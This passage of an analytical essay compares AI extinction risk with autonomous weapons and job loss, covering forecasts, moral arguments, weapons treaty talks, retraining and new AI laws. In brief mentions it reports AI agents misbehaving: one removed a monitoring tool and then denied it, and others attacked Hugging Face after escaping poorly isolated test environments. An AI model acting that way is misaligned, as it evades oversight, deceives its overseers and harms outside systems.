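Nobody can check forecasts that humans will go extinct the way they check weather forecasts, by counting how often it rains on days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. Human extinction has never happened, and nobody would be left to check the forecasts if it did. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, makes the related argument that a scientific claim has to be one people can prove or disprove, and that otherwise it resembles a religious one.

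The forecasts also include little detail about how everyone would die. One suggested route is an engineered virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making one requires the right sequence, temperature and environment, and that a single mistake can ruin the attempt. This is a reason to think extinction is less likely than a takeover that leaves people alive, although it applies only to the virus route.

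Superforecasters, who at least have a track record on other subjects, gave the lowest figure in the table. But in the same tournament they thought AI was very unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July of that year. Their skill at forecasting elections and wars may not carry over to AI.

Price replies that the Challenger engineers had no large trials to rely on either. People who manage risks often have to use rough and contested estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. A government that spends nothing on a risk because the estimates are unreliable is acting as if the risk were zero or nothing could reduce it.

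Doubt about an estimate is also not enough to make the risk negligible. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the warnings are baseless and a 10 per cent chance that Hubinger's figure of 10 per cent is right. She should put the risk at 1 per cent, which is much higher than the level Price would tolerate. The weakness of this reasoning is that it gives some weight to anyone who makes an alarming enough claim, so the minister needs evidence for giving Hubinger a 10 per cent chance of being right rather than one in a million.

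A more serious problem is that all these figures are for the total risk. The calculation needs to know how much a programme would reduce that risk, and the survey organisers did not ask about that. If a programme lowered the risk of extinction by one in a million, nobody could confirm it even a century later.

### Future generations

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is among the most important moral priorities, mainly because so many people may live in it. Suppose 10 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that they count as much as people alive today. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points is then worth about a billion lives rather than 820,000, and the research programme would match the weapons programme if it lowered the risk by about one in a billion. In Jones's model, counting just one future generation the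 size of today's population raises his recommended spending from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent of output.

Some philosophers deny that these future lives should count. Thorstad mentions the view that creating happy people does not make the world better, since those who never exist miss nothing. Others fear that our descendants would suffer. Neither view makes the deaths of 8.2 billion living people less bad, which is why the original example leaves out future generations.

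But if only living people count, and not future generations, extinction is only twice as bad as a disaster that kills half of humanity. The Breakthrough Journal therefore argues that catastrophe, not extinction, should be the standard for judging AI safety. It describes a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people or more.

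Weapons and unemployment rank much closer to loss of control when the risks are compared by their chance of causing a catastrophe. The experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated 24 AI risks over three rounds. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Even assuming that society takes pragmatic measures against the risks, they gave five of them more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These included dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and inequality and unemployment. However, the financial threshold is only about a third of 1 per cent of one year's American output, so an economic slump could pass it while doing far less harm than a million deaths.

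### Tiny chances of vast stakes

Suppose a stranger demands five pounds from a passer-by and says that otherwise he will kill a trillion people by magic. If the passer-by gives this a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of being true, paying would save ten lives in expectation. Philosophers call such cases Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness makes it sensible to bet on God. The view that a tiny chance of something enormous can outweigh any certain good is called fanaticism. Most people think the passer-by should keep the money, which suggests that something is wrong with simply multiplying stakes by probabilities.

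Price accepts that this worry is reasonable in general but thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people give are far from tiny. A 1 per cent risk is 100,000 times the one-in-10-million level he takes from aviation. That answers the objection for the total risk, but the objection could still apply to a single programme, which might change the risk by only one in a million.

A better reply is that small reductions can add up. A thousand programmes that each lower the risk by one in a million together lower it by about one in a thousand, which saves 8.2 million lives in expectation. Someone who ignored every probability below one in 100,000 would reject each programme and forgo the combined benefit. But paying a thousand muggers would achieve almost nothing.

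This reply works only if there is reason to think each programme has the effect claimed for it. A researcher who chooses one in a million just because it sounds modest uses the same trick as the mugger, who needs his victim to admit only that the chance is not zero. The objection is a bigger problem for longtermists than for other people, because with 10 trillion future lives at stake, even a chance of one in a billion would be enough.

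### People with names

In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted identified victims with statistical ones. He observed that people will send money to save a particular little girl who needs an operation, but will hardly care if a cut in hospital funding slightly raises the number of preventable deaths. If an army is about to bomb a house, the family inside faces almost certain death, whereas the research programme improves each person's chance of survival by only 0.01 percentage points, though it does so for everyone on Earth.

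Some philosophers think the family's claim is stronger because morality requires comparing people's claims one at a time rather than adding them up. On this view, no one's claim to a 0.01-point improvement is as strong as a claim to be saved from near-certain death, however many people would get the improvement. This is a serious challenge to the expected-value argument because it rules out multiplying by 8.2 billion.

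The usual reply is that people do add up small risks when they set public policy. A government that always put people in immediate danger first might never pay for vaccines or safer roads, and more people would die. The same view would count against many efforts to prevent harm from autonomous weapons or job loss, because nobody can name the people a weapons treaty would save or the clerks who would keep their jobs in 2035. The objection therefore supports helping people already in danger or harmed, but it does not favour these two risks as a whole over loss of control.

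### Irreversibility and the cost of delay

Extinction would leave nobody to learn from the mistake. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that delaying a transformative technology can be best if the harm it might do is irreversible. Waiting gives people time to learn about the danger while they can still avoid it. This argument supports giving loss of control priority over job loss, since an unemployed person may find other work and a government can change a policy that fails.

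However, delay causes irreversible losses too. Around 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths. A one-year pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.37 percentage points to save as many lives in expectation. If the risk is Hubinger's 10 per cent, the pause would have to remove about a twenty-seventh of it, which might be realistic. It would have to remove nearly all of the risk if the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is right.

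In a set of slides, Jones (2025) considers an AI that greatly speeds up economic growth but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. How much risk people should accept depends on how much they value additional wealth. Someone who still values extra money a good deal might accept a 33 per cent risk. Someone who already has enough possessions and would rather have more years of life should accept 2 per cent or less. But if AI also halved death rates, even the second person should accept about 25 per cent, because dying of cancer is as bad for her as being killed by AI.

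That last step leaves out that everyone's children would die too and no generations would follow, which many people find the worst part of extinction. Halving death rates is also only a hope, and a pause in building the largest models would not stop doctors from using existing ones to look for cures. Still, the calculation is a good objection to anyone who assumes a pause has no downside.

Faster progress might reduce the risk of extinction. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is one of several papers that discuss this possibility, which its literature summary attributes to safety arriving sooner. If humanity faced a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year until it developed protective technology, developing it in 20 years instead of 50 would cut the total risk from about 5 per cent to 2 per cent. That reasoning fails if the danger comes from building superintelligence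 before anyone knows how to align it, because moving faster then leaves less time to find out.

Weapons can also do irreversible harm. Nothing can bring back the children killed in Minab, and if armed groups obtain the design of a cheap autonomous drone, no government can take that knowledge away from them. A society may still recover from such losses, but it could not recover from extinction.

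## What can be done about each risk now

People who prioritize present harms often argue that effort should go where it can succeed. Governments know how to write an arms treaty and pay unemployment benefit, but nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under human control. Lazar and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023, writing that people could start reducing the harm from existing systems immediately.

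### Tractability and neglectedness

A problem is tractable if more effort would solve a good part of it, and neglected if few people and little money go to it now. Neglectedness matters because the first people to work on a problem can usually make the easiest improvements. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed a formula that combines both with the size of the problem:

benefit per extra dollar = benefit per point of the problem solved × points solved per 1% more resources × % more resources per extra dollar

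The three terms measure scale, tractability and neglectedness. Suppose two problems are equally bad, but the first gets $1 billion a year and the second gets $10 million. An extra $1 million increases spending on the first by 0.1 per cent and on the second by 10 per cent. If the second problem is ten times less tractable, the money still does ten times as much good there.

People who prioritize present harms argue that loss of control is almost intractable, so working on it would achieve little however serious or neglected the problem is. Remedies for visible harms are also easier to test. A government can offer retraining to a randomly chosen group of unemployed people and compare their later earnings with those of the people not chosen, but it can't run a similar trial of ways to prevent human extinction.

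The usual reply is that nobody can know how hard a problem is to solve until people have worked on it. People can also know a remedy without being able to apply it, as the talks on autonomous weapons show.

### A decade of talks on weapons

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014, and the treaty's 2016 review conference set up an expert group on them. By the next review conference, in December 2021, 68 states wanted a legal instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails*. The conference instead told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" and gave it ten days of meetings in 2022.

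Human Rights Watch (2022) concluded that the CCW was unlikely to produce a treaty on these weapons. Its members lacked a common purpose and had set no deadlines, and each of them could block a decision.

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on states to conclude a binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026. A few weeks later, Russia objected to observers at the CCW's annual meeting, so the delegates had to hold the whole meeting informally, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. The delegates gave the expert group three more years to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding.

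Supporters of a treaty had meanwhile turned to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, as the Arms Control Association explains. In November 2023, 164 states backed the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) suggests that some states wanted a long CCW mandate to keep the work from developing in the Assembly.

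The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on a resolution every year since. The vote was 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in favour. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

Support in the committee has therefore hardly changed since 2023, but the request has become stronger. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the 2025 resolution asked the CCW to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiation". The 2026 resolution called for negotiations, though neither resolution is binding on states.

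### The text of 4 September 2026

The expert group met formally for 30 days over three years, working on a draft by its chair, Robert in den Bosch. On 4 September 2026 the group adopted the final text by consensus, and in den Bosch called it "a monumental result". The text includes a definition, a requirement of human control, measures to reduce risks throughout a weapon's life, and measures on accountability.

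To get consensus, the group gave up much of what most states had supported. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to design and development, ethics, predictability and traceability. The changes also limited the text to international humanitarian law, leaving out other international law such as human rights law. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute.

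These cuts affect problems that armies already have. Traceability means being able to reconstruct how a system reached its result, which the American military could not do for the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. According to *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian report from РБК-Україна, the American and Russian delegations also removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike. That requirement would have come closer than anything else in the draft to addressing the reported killings in Gaza.

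Even so, Human Rights Watch considered the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. It counted 76 states in favour of doing so, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

### The Review Conference

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that the dispute was over the rights of observers. Russia's procedural objections led to several formal meetings being cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

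Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations and wanted states to agree a treaty within a year. Russia, the United States and Israel opposed binding rules. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, according to РБК-Україна, relaying The Guardian. None of those six had voted against the October resolution. A state can evidently support negotiating an "instrument" without wanting a treaty, so support for binding law is narrower than the 163 votes suggest. China and Iran, however, said they supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one.

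The delegates finished negotiating shortly before five on Saturday morning, 21 November. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia rejected the word "negotiate". The conference instead told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years. The group can recommend whether that instrument should be a binding protocol, according to A News.

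Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had missed an opportunity. The group's 2021 mandate was already to "elaborate, by consensus", but it covered "possible measures", and five years later the group was elaborating "an instrument". That is progress, since an instrument is at least a definite document, but a non-binding one would still fully meet the mandate.

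### How consensus worked

Any of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* points out that any agreement was therefore likely to be limited to the little that all parties would support. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately dragged out the talks, while the American delegation looked for a statement everyone could accept.

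Several military powers had reason to be glad of Russia's objections, because a government that does not want a treaty can keep quiet while another one objects. If Russia had given way, one of them might have had to object in its place, so it would be too simple to blame Russia alone.

Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying The Guardian, reports that the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That leaves out a 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, though the protocol deals mainly with clearing unexploded munitions and bans no weapon. The CCW did ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had made wide use of them. Consensus can therefore produce a ban when the major powers do not much want the weapon.

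### Treaties without the major powers

States can make a treaty among themselves without everyone's consent. Human Rights Watch (2021) gives the treaties banning landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons as examples. Supporters negotiated the first two in separate processes, and a conference set up by the UN General Assembly produced the third. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told The Guardian that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

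The CCW also allows negotiations to start without consensus. Under Article 8, any state can propose a new protocol, and the Secretary-General must convene a negotiating conference if a majority of the parties agree. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts that majority at 65. Seventy parties supported negotiations in September, so there may be enough votes. But some of the 70 may want to negotiate only if Russia and the United States take part, and the procedure cannot make either country join the resulting protocol.

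The landmine treaty influenced countries that never joined it. Fortune (2021) reports that many arms makers stopped producing mines, and that the American government promised in 2014 not to use them outside the Korean peninsula. But the Trump administration cancelled that promise in 2020, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all worried about Russia, began leaving the treaty. Their decision supports the view of Robert Trager, a professor of international relations, who told Fortune that countries are unlikely to give up autonomous weapons on their own if they fear an adversary will get them.

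A ban on autonomous weapons would also be harder to check than a ban on landmines. An inspector who finds a mine has found a violation, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that doesn't, and its owner could switch it from one mode to the other with a software update. A treaty could still discourage exports and give soldiers grounds to refuse an order, but governments would often have to take each other's word that they were complying.

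### Helping workers

Job loss looks like the easiest of the three risks to address, because a government can help people who lose their jobs without a rival's consent. In most American states, unemployment insurance pays eligible laid-off workers part of their former wages for up to 26 weeks, which gives them time to look for work.

People who have not yet had a job usually cannot claim unemployment benefits. Extending benefits to graduates looking for a first job would help, but it would also support many whose difficulties have nothing to do with AI.

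Retraining has a mixed record. A large randomised trial of American federal employment programmes found that help from career advisers raised earnings, but that access to training funds added little within 30 months. The economist Benjamin Hyman studied workers who had lost their jobs to foreign competition and applied for a programme offering retraining and extended benefits. Some applications went to lenient officials and others to strict ones, so approval depended partly on luck. Approval raised a worker's total earnings over the next ten years by about $50,000, although the yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period.

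Training for a specific industry has done better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that screen applicants and train them for jobs local employers need to fill. Participants' earnings rose by more than a tenth, and in the best programmes by about a third. But the programmes turned away people who seemed unlikely to finish, and some trained people for technical support, which AI may now be able to do. Retraining also cannot help much if employers in every suitable occupation are hiring fewer people.

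Other measures are meant to inform governments. American law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. Since 2025, New York has asked employers on its form for these notices whether automation contributed, and early press reports found that no company had said it did. Yet employers told Challenger, Gray & Christmas that AI was behind more than 140,000 announced cuts in 2026. Companies that cite AI to impress investors have no such reason to mention it on a state form. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner have proposed requiring companies to report AI-related layoffs to the federal government, but this would miss firms that simply stop hiring.

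In 2026 California banned employers from firing people based solely on an AI system's decision. The ban protects a worker whom software has wrongly rated as unproductive, but it does little about displacement, because a manager can still decide to replace a clerk with software.

A few proposals would give employers less reason to automate. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera calculated that American taxes took more than a quarter of the return to labour in the 2010s but only about 5 to 10 per cent of the return to equipment and software. A firm can therefore save money by automating a task even when the machine is no better than the worker. They estimated that the best mix of taxes in their model would raise employment by about 4 per cent, but no government has tried it. The change would also raise the cost of machines that make workers more productive.

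All the evidence on retraining comes from before companies used AI widely. It shows that governments can help some people who lose their jobs, but it doesn't show that governments can prevent AI from causing mass unemployment.

### Rules for advanced AI

Some causes of small-scale loss of control are ordinary problems that engineers know how to fix, such as the badly isolated test environments that contributed to the incidents of 2026. The claim that loss of control offers nothing definite to fix is much stronger for superintelligence.

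Lawmakers have mostly tried to make companies disclose what they are doing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

- publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, which include a model evading its developer's control and causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage;
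- report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days;
- refrain from punishing employees who warn of a catastrophic danger.

The law also requires a company to report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. This rule might cover an incident OpenAI later reported, in which an agent removed a monitoring tool in October and then denied it. But the company makes the first judgement about how serious the incident was. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

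New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives companies 72 hours to report safety incidents. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Companies with the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers depend on a company offering its model in Europe, so it is less clear what the Commission could do about agents that run only inside an American laboratory.

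On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord under which the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reports that Trump described this as the companies policing themselves. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can take a company to court for breaking it.

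None of these rules requires a company to show, before building a model, that it could regain control of it. California's law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Disclosure can still reduce the risk indirectly, because regulators, customers and other companies can learn from disclosed incidents. But these laws are too new for anyone to have measured this effect.

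### Money and staff

Few reliable figures exist on the resources devoted to each risk, and they measure different things. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 1,100 people were working on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 of them in technical research. His count relies on lists of organisations and guesses about their size, so it could easily be wrong by several hundred. It also covers work on risks other than loss of control.

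The United States spends about 0.1 per cent of its output, or about $30 billion a year, on training and other programmes to help people find work, according to OECD data. Most of that money goes to people whose unemployment has nothing to do with AI. Even if only 1 per cent of the total helped workers displaced by AI, that would be $300 million, enough to pay 1,100 people about $270,000 each.

The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, although this includes unarmed vehicles and drones that a person controls. The CCW's expert group on autonomous weapons had ten days of formal meetings that year. National officials and campaigners also work on limiting these weapons, but all these efforts together probably cost only a small fraction of what is spent on building them.

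Loss of control and weapons diplomacy therefore both look neglected compared with helping the unemployed, but an extra dollar spent on them would not necessarily do more good. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, neglectedness only helps if tractability is above zero. Another diplomat in Geneva could not have changed Russia's vote, and a researcher with no promising idea won't find one just because the field is small.

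### Whether the visible risks are easier to reduce

The visible risks, autonomous weapons and job loss, have so far not been easier to reduce than loss of control. After more than a decade of talks, no treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons, and armies have kept developing them. The hiring gap among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI has kept widening, and nobody has shown that any policy has slowed it. New laws on loss of control have come more quickly, but incidents have also increased.

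The laws do not show that loss of control is the easier risk to address. California needed only its own legislature and governor to act, while the CCW needed 128 governments. A treaty to limit superintelligence would face the same obstacle as one on weapons, because each power would worry that its rivals were cheating. A single government can also restrict its own autonomous weapons without a treaty, as the United States partly did in a 2012 directive.

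People who put present harms first can reply that remedies exist but governments have failed to use them. A new American administration could accept limits on autonomous weapons or pay unemployment benefits for longer, with roughly predictable results, but a change of government would not provide a method for aligning a superintelligent system. The reply works well for compensation and legal limits on weapons. It works less well for mass unemployment, which might require governments to find a new way of sharing income when most people can no longer earn it.

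The best choice also depends on who is choosing. A machine-learning engineer can improve the monitoring of AI agents this year, but can do little about a Russian veto. A Brazilian diplomat can gather the 65 governments needed for a conference on autonomous weapons, but probably cannot make OpenAI's test environments more secure.

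## Whether warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms

Monitoring AI agents and negotiating over weapons are different jobs, but the two causes compete for the same headlines, parliamentary time and grants. Critics of the extinction warnings make the distraction argument, the claim that discussion of existential risk from AI takes attention or resources from harms AI causes today.

Whether warnings of extinction draw attention from present harms is a separate question from whether the warnings are true. A real danger can still take attention from other problems, and people can believe in an imaginary one without neglecting anything else.

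### The argument in steps

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument from articles, interviews and blog posts:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate public debate on AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
   - AI companies frame that debate around future risks;
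   - politicians concentrate on laws about possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the real harms AI causes today.
3. It therefore distracts from those harms.

They find little support for the first premise. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the fear. Tobacco and energy executives also dominated policy debates, usually by playing down risks. When Google's Gemini model produced biased images in 2024, Google's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. A company that wanted to discuss only the distant future would not have responded this way.

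Some of this evidence is now out of date. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI steered public debate towards future dangers, and the White House accord left companies to police themselves. These events make two of the four effects more plausible, but it's still unclear whether talk of extinction caused them. The president had dismissed new guardrails, which probably did more than such talk to weaken the accord.

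The second premise assumes that attention is fixed, so that one subject gains only what another loses. Swoboda and colleagues doubt this but concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a company worried about bias might spend money on cleaning its training data, which someone worried about superintelligence might consider useless. (One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause.)

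*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and argues that people should generally assume such claims of distraction are false. That assumption is too broad, because whether one risk distracts from another may depend on whether the claim is about public concern, press coverage, legislation, or money and talent. A person can easily worry about a second danger, but a newspaper has only one front page and a researcher cannot spend the same year on two projects.

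A critic can also accept that attention to present harms has grown but argue that it would have grown more without the warnings. Most of the evidence Swoboda and colleagues use is about trends, which cannot settle that question, whereas an experiment can do so by comparing people who have read the warnings with people who have not.

### Three experiments on public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

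One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the texts would differ only in content.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The table shows how reading about extinction changed the ratings. An asterisk marks changes that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses.

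| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in February they slightly increased it.

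Only the fall of 0.42 points in May suggests distraction, and its corrected p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Perhaps biased software seems less important to someone who has just read about human extinction. But the June experiment was larger, and each participant rated every statement instead of one from each category. It found a small rise that could easily be due to chance. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, so any distraction of this kind looks small.

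In June, participants in every group thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, though extinction would be worse than biased software. A ten-point scale may be too short to show the difference.

The experiments have several limits. Participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, whereas real readers have seen such warnings for years. They came from a paid survey panel and were not legislators, editors or heads of foundations. The immediate harms that Hoes and Gilardi name include bias, misinformation and job losses, so the results are weaker evidence about weapons. Above all, participants could give every harm the highest rating, but a parliament has limited time and must choose which bills to debate first.

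*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, makes a similar distinction. It treats the result as evidence that the warnings do not distract individuals, but considers their effect on institutions' agendas, funding and choice of experts an open question. Hoes is more cautious than her paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

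### What people choose when they have to choose

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, did force people to choose. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time, from a set of 18, and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Each person did this 15 times. They wanted to find out which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition.

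The test used three messages on each of six themes. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. Autonomous weapons were not among the themes.

Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to demand action on AI risks, including extinction. They had already chosen jobs and children as promising themes based on a survey that June, so the result suited the strategy they were recommending. Still, extinction seems unlikely to be drawing attention away from jobs among people who rank it last.

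The test took place before the warnings of September 2026. The table below gives some 2026 results from Quinnipiac University Poll (2026); Fox News; Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026); The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which reports a survey for Politico; and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Source | Date | View | Share of Americans polled |
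|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March | AI is likely to reduce the number of jobs | 70% |
| Fox News | Spring | Uncomfortable with the military using autonomous weapons | Nearly two-thirds |
| Jain | May–June | AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% |
| The Blaze | Mid-September | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | End of September | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |

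These figures do not show which risk worries people most, because being "concerned" about a threat is a much weaker view than thinking it likely. They also do not show that fear of extinction more than doubled over the summer, because the pollsters asked different questions.

Polls show that large majorities can worry about jobs, weapons and extinction in the same year. Concern about jobs was already rising in June, according to the Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). It was still widespread when YouGov questioned 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a week after Jacob Coxon's posts. In that survey, people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. This fits the idea that one worry adds to another, though a general dislike of AI could explain both the job fears and the wider pessimism.

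Most respondents to the CBS survey worried that AI would harm people by acting on its own, and a larger share worried that people would use it to harm others. So the extinction warnings had not made the public forget about misuse.

Readers on the left have heard much of the case against warning of extinction, but it does not seem to have persuaded them. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 per cent of American liberals were concerned about this in 2023 and 61 per cent are now. The share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent.

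People can also believe in a danger without giving it priority. Only 6 per cent of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, and only about 2 per cent thought it likely and did name AI. If fear of extinction barely makes people prioritise AI, it can hardly be drawing much public concern away from other issues.

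### Press coverage and who counts as an expert

The critics have a stronger case about the press. Philip Ball argues in Prospect that journalists covering the resignation of Coxon, a 27-year-old junior researcher, hardly asked what qualified him to predict the end of humanity. Ball describes a television presenter whose only response was "Wow" when Hinton endorsed Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk. He also quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complains that reporters believe industry insiders, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and put critics in a "sceptics box".

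Insiders at AI companies know things that outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models behave in tests. But a forecast of extinction also depends on how governments, armies and companies would respond, and machine-learning researchers have no special knowledge of that. Ball is therefore right that reporters should talk to more kinds of expert. His complaint applies less well to warnings from people outside the AI companies, such as Bengio.

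The Nation argues that a debate dominated by AI escaping control helps people avoid thinking about AI that does what it is told. Its example is Lavender, the Israeli targeting program. Lavender's reported victims died because the system and its users did what was intended, so no amount of progress on misalignment would have saved them.

That is a good reason to care about obedient AI, but it does not show that warnings of extinction stopped anyone from caring about it. The Israeli officers' testimony appeared in April 2024, and governments that supported Israel had political reasons for not acting on it. The Nation doesn't dismiss the fear of extinction either. It calls AI the most dangerous technology since nuclear weapons and urges governments to nationalise AI companies and set up an international system against proliferation. Both measures might also help prevent a loss of control.

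The two articles are evidence that attention to extinction warnings can spill over to other harms. Both begin with Coxon, but Ball then turns to job losses and energy use, and The Nation turns to Gaza. Coxon's posts gave critics of the extinction warnings an occasion to write about the problems they consider more important.

Google searches give a rough idea of how such coverage affects readers' interest. After the warnings of spring 2023, searches for AI ethics and algorithmic bias rose. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell, but their changes over time did not track interest in extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Americans hardly searched for "AI regulation" during two years of extinction warnings, and began to do so only in August 2025, when newspapers reported on a present harm, suicides linked to chatbots.

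Diversion is still most plausible in the press, at least for a few weeks, because editors have limited space and like dramatic stories. Hoes and Gilardi cite research finding that alarmist British headlines about AI often raised existential themes. To show diversion, researchers would have to compare the number of stories about AI's effects on jobs and war before and after an event such as Coxon's resignation, and account for other news.

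### Laws and the regulatory-capture charge

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in Prospect that regulating for "a future fantasy" means giving up on the technology that already exists. In Scientific American, Bender and Alex Hanna urge policymakers to rely on research into existing harms, such as heavier policing of Black and Indigenous families.

Swoboda and colleagues answer with examples of politicians who addressed present harms. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement as well as catastrophic risks. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Later events weakened these examples. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and California has since passed a law on catastrophic risk. But Trump's reason for revoking the order was not worry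 about extinction, and California also went on to restrict the use of software to fire workers.

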